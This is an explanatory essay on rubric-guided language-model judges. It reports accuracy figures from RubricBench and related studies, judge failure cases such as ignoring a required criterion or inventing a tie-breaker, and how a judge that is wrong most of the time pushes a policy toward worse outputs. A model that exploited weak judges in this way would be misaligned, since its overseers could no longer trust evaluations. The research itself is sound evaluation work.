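In a smaller test on 100 pairs, people also applied both kinds of rubric. With human-written rubrics, people were right 92% of the time and Gemini 83%. With Gemini's rubrics, people were right 61% of the time and Gemini 54%. Accuracy therefore depended more on the rubric, which changed it by about 30 points, than on the judge, which changed it by 7 to 9. Only two people took part, and neither judged without a rubric, but the pattern is too strong to be chance.

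One request shows what the models' criteria lacked. A user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to identify the missing rate, ask for it, and avoid calculating from a guess. The model's rubric checked the calculation instead, so it favored an answer that assumed 3%. Any of these judges could surely tell whether an answer asks for the interest rate if the rubric included that criterion.

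The size of the difference is partly due to how Zhang and colleagues chose the pairs, since they looked for ones where superficial features mislead a judge. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Support Vector Rubrics* that GPT-OSS-120B, judging without a rubric, was right 87.0% of the time on average across three more ordinary collections of comparisons. Using its own rubrics lowered this to 78.5%. A judge may be able to recognize good answers by features that its checklist leaves out, and following a poor checklist can then make its judgments less accurate.

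Newer models and more elaborate methods have not removed the problem. In Sun and colleagues' tests on RubricBench, GPT-5.4 scored 61.1% without a rubric and 60.3% with its own. Tkachenko and colleagues had GPT-5.1 draft several rubrics, add missing criteria and remove misleading ones. The resulting rubrics identified the better answer 59.8% of the time, even though the researchers excluded pairs with nearly equal scores.

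### The errors that remain

Even with human-written rubrics, the best judge was wrong about 15% of the time. People using the same rubrics were wrong on 8% of the smaller sample, so some of the judge's errors must come from the rubrics or from pairs on which reasonable people disagree. The rest come from how models apply the criteria.

Zhang and colleagues describe several such failures. In one case, a judge noted that an answer lacked the complete code the rubric required, then preferred it anyway for its better explanation. In another, the request was for a story about a real National Football League quarterback. One answer invented a name, but the judge chose it because it met four of the five criteria, treating all five as equally important. When both answers met every criterion, a judge made up an extra one to break the tie.

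Counting criteria without enforcing the essential one is similar to the fault in the weighted sums used for medical training, where easy points made up for a missing decision. Better weights or mandatory criteria might prevent some of these errors, even with the same judge.

### Learning the criteria from people's choices

A language model can write the criteria instead of people. Sun and colleagues used about 36,600 pairs of answers from HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences. GPT-OSS-120B compared the preferred and rejected answers and proposed criteria that distinguished them. A small network then learned which criteria to apply to a given prompt, and training also set a weight for each criterion. The system derived further criteria from pairs it still got wrong or only barely got right.

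With six of the learned criteria per prompt, GPT-OSS-120B judged 82.8% of RubricBench pairs correctly, compared with 83.1% using human-written rubrics and 59.0% using its own. Four other judges scored between 77.4% and 82.4% with the learned criteria. When Sun and colleagues gave the six criteria equal weight, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell to 64.3%, so most of the benefit depended on weighting the criteria by importance.

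The same model wrote poor criteria from the prompt alone but useful ones from examples of what people prefer. It could describe the relevant distinctions, but it needed human choices to identify which ones mattered. This is encouraging for experts who recognize good work but can't easily describe it. However, the test was favorable because RubricBench took some of its pairs from HelpSteer3. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that overlapped with the test, but the annotators' general tastes would still carry over. The learned criteria also did worse than human-written ones on safety (83.8% against 92.5%), and nobody has yet used them to train a policy.

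### From small models to experts

These results show a limit of the generation-verification gap. As the fiction experiments show, a judge with good criteria can train a policy to write better answers than the judge could write itself. But a judge that can apply criteria can't necessarily identify which ones matter, and on difficult comparisons most of that knowledge came from people. Even Motwani and colleagues' method, which needs no human preferences, starts from a list of qualities that people chose.

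It is less clear that an expert judging a stronger model has the same advantage as a small model judging itself. The gap in fiction grew with model size, but the writer and the judge grew together in that experiment, whereas an expert's ability stays roughly fixed while the models improve. The closest parallel in the fiction experiments is the frozen judge, which kept guiding a policy that had surpassed it. That policy was still weaker than a model twice its original size, so it was only modestly ahead of the judge.

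Strong models can also be better at judging solutions than at writing them. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three strong models checked their own solutions to very hard mathematics problems step by step. According to human annotators, the models consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. Approving every step would have made these shares equal, so the models must have rejected more incorrect steps than correct ones. However, *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that this gap between judging and writing is not universal and depends on the problem's difficulty and the abilities of both writer and judge.

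The ability of the model that wrote a solution mainly affects how well judges catch mistakes. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that model judges accepted most correct solutions regardless of which model wrote them, but caught far fewer of the wrong solutions when a stronger model wrote them. Weak models often make obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models' errors are harder to see. Tkachenko and colleagues expect flaws in open-ended answers to become subtler in the same way, and recommend that experts always review model-written rubrics.

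Human experts may be more reliable than these judges, since they can look things up, consult colleagues and notice when an answer conflicts with their experience. RubricBench can't show whether this is true, because its answers come from collections published in 2024 and 2025 and were written by models much weaker than current ones. Its annotators also wrote criteria for fairly general requests, not for problems at the edge of a profession's knowledge.

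Experts' judgments could be useful even if they were often wrong. In the example with two kinds of story, a judge who is right 75% of the time brings the policy to 92% good stories in ten steps, and a judge who is right 60% of the time does so in 25. But a judge who is right only 45% of the time, because the worse stories are slightly more persuasive, gradually trains the policy to write the worse kind.
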